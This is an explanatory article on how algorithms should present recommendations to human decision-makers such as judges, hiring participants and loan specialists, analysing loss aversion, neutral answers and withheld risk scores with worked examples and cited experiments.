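If a miss after a "jail" recommendation carries an extra loss, the judge is too cautious with every defendant in the "jail" group. Moving borderline defendants into the "release" group shrinks the "jail" group, so the extra loss distorts fewer decisions. The judge also learns that a "jail" recommendation now indicates a higher risk.

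With equal losses of 1 and an extra loss of 1 for a miss after "jail", the best value of m rises from 0.5 to 0.526. Using this value lowers the expected loss from 0.1319 to 0.1316. The expected loss for a judge who bears no extra loss is 0.125, so the change removes only about 5% of the loss that the distortion adds.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general result under several conditions. The judge's and the program's private information must be unrelated once we account for what both know. Each side's information must reduce to a single number that rises with risk. They also assume smooth distributions and a single best cutoff. Even then, the result covers only small extra costs, and they note that in some unusual cases the best cutoff moves in the opposite direction.

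Loss aversion adds an extra cost after both recommendations, and the two have opposite effects on m. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, these effects cancel in the two-score example and the best m stays at 0.5 for any λ. If a miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, the results are:

| λ | Best m | Expected loss with m = 0.5 | Expected loss with the best m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
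| 2 | 0.49 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.385 | 0.329 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.587 | 0.392 |

In this case the program should recommend release less often. McLaughlin and Spiess emphasize recommending jail less often, but they set the extra loss from a false alarm to zero. A designer therefore needs to know which recommendation people follow too often, and how much loss that causes, before changing the rule.

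At ordinary values of λ, the change is hardly worth making. At very high values, the judge behaves almost like the clerk, so the best rule is again close to the program's own decision.

### A neutral answer

The program could also give a third answer, "don't know", for cases in the middle. McLaughlin and Spiess cite an algorithm for predicting sepsis that can do this.

The neutral answer gives the judge more information, because three answers divide the cases more finely than two. It also avoids giving the judge a recommended option to compare outcomes with, so the threshold is the same as without advice.

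In the two-score example with equal costs, the best rules lead to the following numbers of errors in 1,000 cases:

| Program's answers | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Release" or "jail" | 125 | 139 |
| "Release", "don't know" or "jail" | 83 | 89 |

When λ = 1, the neutral answer, "don't know", prevents about 42 errors, all because it gives additional information. When λ = 2, it prevents about 50 errors, 8 more than before, because it also reduces the distortion. The best rule gives each answer in a third of cases when λ = 1, and answers "don't know" slightly more often, in 36% of cases, when λ = 2.

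McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if a machine can give a neutral answer, some rule for choosing its advice does at least as well as both the human alone and the machine alone. If the machine always returns "don't know", the human decides as they would have without it. If it always recommends its own decision, a human with λ above 1 overrules it only on strong evidence and so does no worse than the machine. Both are possible rules, so the best rule does at least as well as either.

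This does not guarantee an improvement, since the best rule might be to say nothing. The guarantee also assumes that people interpret their own evidence correctly. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied misinterpreted theirs, so a "don't know" would have left more decisions to their mistaken judgement.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a similar three-way design to screen reports of child maltreatment. Its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the software selects "screen-in" by default for high-risk reports and "screen-out" for low-risk ones. A report counts as low-risk if it scores 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old. Reports in between have no default. Supervisors regularly override the defaults.

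### Risk scores that imply a recommendation

If a program shows a risk score and a recommendation that follows automatically from it, McLaughlin and Spiess' model implies that the designer should remove the recommendation, because it adds no information and can distort the judge's decision. If the judge still infers a recommendation from the score, the designer can withhold some of the scores.

The paper's example uses the earlier, noisier case, in which a defendant's risk is the average of the judge's score, H, and the program's score, M. Each type of error carries a loss of 1. This time, only misses carry an extra loss, which is 1 when M is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

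A judge who sees the score and bears no extra loss releases the defendant if H + M is at most 1. When M is above 1/2, the extra loss lowers the judge's risk threshold for release from 1/2 to 1/3, so the judge releases only if H + M is at most 2/3. For example, a defendant with H = 0.2 and M = 0.6 has a 40% risk. The designer would want this defendant released, but the judge chooses jail.

Now suppose the program withholds the score whenever M is within a distance ε of 1/2. The judge knows that M averages 1/2 in these cases, which does not favour either option, and releases the defendant if H is at most 1/2. For ε of at least 1/6, the expected loss is

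1/3 + ε³/3 + (1/2 − ε)³/6.

The first term is the loss when the judge uses every score correctly. The second is the added loss from the missing information, and the third is the distortion that remains when the judge sees a high score. The total is lowest at ε = 0.207, which means withholding the score when M is between 0.293 and 0.707.

| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.375 |
| All scores shown, no extra cost | 0.333 |
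| All scores shown, extra cost for misses | 0.349 |
| Middle scores withheld, extra cost for misses | 0.340 |
| Middle scores withheld, no extra cost | 0.336 |

Withholding about 41% of the scores removes just over half of the expected loss that the distortion adds. This works because scores near 1/2 contain little useful information but can still change the judge's threshold. With ε = 0.05, the missing information adds only 0.00004 to the expected loss, while removing the distortion lowers it by 0.0028.

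All of this gain comes from cases with M above 1/2, and withholding scores below 1/2 only removes information. The article's prose places the distortion just below 1/2, but its formula places it above 1/2.

The designer still has to withhold some of those lower scores, because the judge can learn from a missing one. Suppose the program withheld the score only when M was between 0.5 and 0.7. The judge would work out that a missing M averages 0.6, which implies a 55% risk, and could treat the missing score as advice to jail. They would then release only defendants with H below about 0.07, while the designer, with the same information, would release those with H up to 0.4.

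For the same reason, the guarantee is weaker for withheld scores than for a neutral answer. If the program withholds every score, the judge may assume that each defendant has the average risk. With a threshold of 20% and an average risk of 30%, withholding every score would amount to advising the judge to jail everyone. McLaughlin and Spiess can therefore guarantee a result at least as good as the human's alone only if the average risk does not imply a recommendation.

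Some child welfare caseworkers already ignore risk scores in the middle of the range, according to transcripts of their discussions analyzed in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Withholding those scores from them would do little harm, but it would not help much either, since a score they disregard is unlikely to distort their decisions.

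### A hiring experiment with five kinds of advice

McLaughlin and Spiess tested different recommendation rules in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, compared with 60% for sales and 40% for communications. Either piece of information alone could get 76% of decisions right.

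| Algorithm's rule | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Its own best decision | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Its own best decision, with some advice withheld | Reject | None | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Best decision for non-engineers | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Best decision for non-engineers, with some advice withheld | Reject | None | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

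The rules differ most clearly on type E. At least half of these applicants were good, so an algorithm deciding alone would hire them. But participants already knew to hire the engineers, and most of the other type E applicants were bad. Advice to reject type E was therefore more useful, even though it was wrong for the engineers.

Withholding advice on types B and C improved the first rule by 2.6 percentage points. The second rule did 1.5 points worse, but that difference could be chance. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the last rule in the table, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants may have found it too complicated. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 misunderstood something about their algorithm. Participants without advice also did worse than their information allowed, so participants often made poor decisions when the algorithm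 gave no recommendation.

The experiment tests the remedies but not reference dependence. Participants with λ = 1 could also benefit from better information, and the experiment did not measure λ or change the penalty for errors participants made when they went against the advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess also show how a designer could choose recommendations from records of unassisted decisions. Let κ be how many times as likely people are to follow a contrary recommendation when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. If both errors are equally bad, recommending the opposite decision helps when the share of mistakes among the original decisions is at least

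1 / (1 + κ).

For example, 43% of the type A applicants whom participants hired without advice were bad. If κ = 1, the share of bad applicants needed to justify rejection is 50%, so the algorithm should not recommend rejecting type A. If κ = 2, the share needed is 33%, so the recommendation helps. Someone who follows nearly every recommendation has κ close to 1, however much they know, so a designer who expects people to follow advice too often should recommend a change less often.

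A designer could instead assign several rules at random and keep the one that works best for each type of case. The designer doesn't need to know λ, because the results already include any effect of reference points. This method only works if people respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it.

### Simpler scores for loan specialists

Withholding some of the detail in a score can also help people who misjudge probabilities. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny applications based on real loans, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some received no AI advice, some saw the AI's exact score, and the others learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

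The 50% threshold worked best. Specialists in that group were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score.

Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the result to how people update their beliefs. A specialist who sees an AI score only slightly in favour of approval may wrongly deny the loan. If the specialist learns only that the score is above 50%, they can't distinguish that loan from those with much higher scores, so they are more likely to approve it.

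A reference point could produce the same improvement. People may treat "above 50%" as a recommendation to approve and follow it more closely than an exact score. In this experiment, that would raise accuracy because the specialists' own reading of the application added nothing to the AI's prediction. The results therefore don't distinguish loss aversion from misjudged probabilities, or show what would happen if people had useful private information.

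The lack of private information also explains why the AI's own decision was a good recommendation here but not in the hiring game. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, finds that simplifying information can sometimes correct biased updating without losing any of the information's value, but that the bias is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

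### How people respond when advice is missing

People may react to missing advice in ways the model leaves out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the decisions of 455 people who each answered eight questions about personal finance. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group always received advice. In the other, the AI withheld it on two of the first six questions, chosen at random. Both groups then received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's answer.

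| Participants | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the confident and less confident participants is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. For the confident participants, withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the AI always gave advice, but was 61% before and 67% after the AI first withheld it.

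Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinions. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased. The constant-advice group also received two recommendations to switch to a different good answer, even if their first choice was good. That could have annoyed them, although the researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements mattered.

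This experiment tests only the remedy, since the advice was always correct and the experiment did not vary how bad errors felt. The results still matter for the model, which assumes that withholding advice in some cases does not directly change how people respond in others. If withholding makes confident people more willing to accept the remaining recommendations, it helps those who follow advice too little but could add to the distortion for those who already follow it too closely.

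### Who loses when the program withholds advice

Withholding scores deprives people who are not loss averse of useful information. In the example, their expected loss rises by 0.003, while that of loss-averse people falls by 0.008. Withholding the scores therefore lowers the average loss only if more than about 26% of users are as loss averse as those in the example.

A designer could reduce this problem by giving different people different advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong used loan specialists' past decisions to choose a threshold for each person. They predict that this would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 percentage points, and that about 45% of the specialists would receive a threshold other than the standard 50%. To choose in the same way which advice to withhold from each person, a designer would need enough of that person's past decisions to distinguish loss aversion from useful disagreement.

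Withholding advice can also remove protection from blame. Suppose a judge releases more people after a "release" recommendation because half the blame for a miss would fall on the program. A neutral answer lowers the risk at which the judge jails someone from 33% back to 20%. A designer who agrees with the judge about how bad each kind of error is would welcome that change, but a legislature that thinks judges jail too many people would not.

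### A score alone, or the human's judgement first

The table compares errors in 1,000 cases under several designs, using the noisier example and assuming that loss aversion affects both kinds of error. The designs that withhold advice do so for the middle half of the program's scores.

| What the judge sees | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 375 | 375 |
| "Release" or "jail" | 344 | 375 |
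| "Release", "don't know" or "jail" | 340 | 344 |
| Every score | 333 | 364 |
| Every score except the middle half | 339 | 344 |

With only two answers and λ = 2, the judge never overrules the program, so the advice is worth nothing. Showing all the scores prevents 11 errors, while withholding the middle ones prevents 31.

The figure of 364 applies if the judge reads a recommendation into every score. If the judge does not, showing every score leads to 333 errors for any λ and is the best design in the table. Kentucky offers some evidence that an explicit recommendation has an additional effect, because judges there already had the risk levels when the law added a recommendation.

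A score alone can also improve real decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of giving supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and later maltreatment referrals fell. The trial tested only the score, so it does not show whether adding a recommendation would have helped or hurt.

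Where the law allows it, a machine could decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the gain from assisting humans with AI predictions was negligible. Withholding advice on the harder cases would also avoid giving people a reference point.

Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the advice. They then follow the advice less, perhaps because their own plan has become the reference point. In the break-even example with λ = 2, their own plan is a better reference point than the recommendation only if the machine is less than about 64% accurate. Below that accuracy, giving no advice works just as well.

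Asking first is more useful if the program uses the answer to decide whether to give advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested this approach on risk predictions. Among participants who always received advice, the algorithm's prediction was more accurate than their own first prediction in only 42% of cases. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, the research found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the rest, and that choosing when to withhold it could improve their accuracy.
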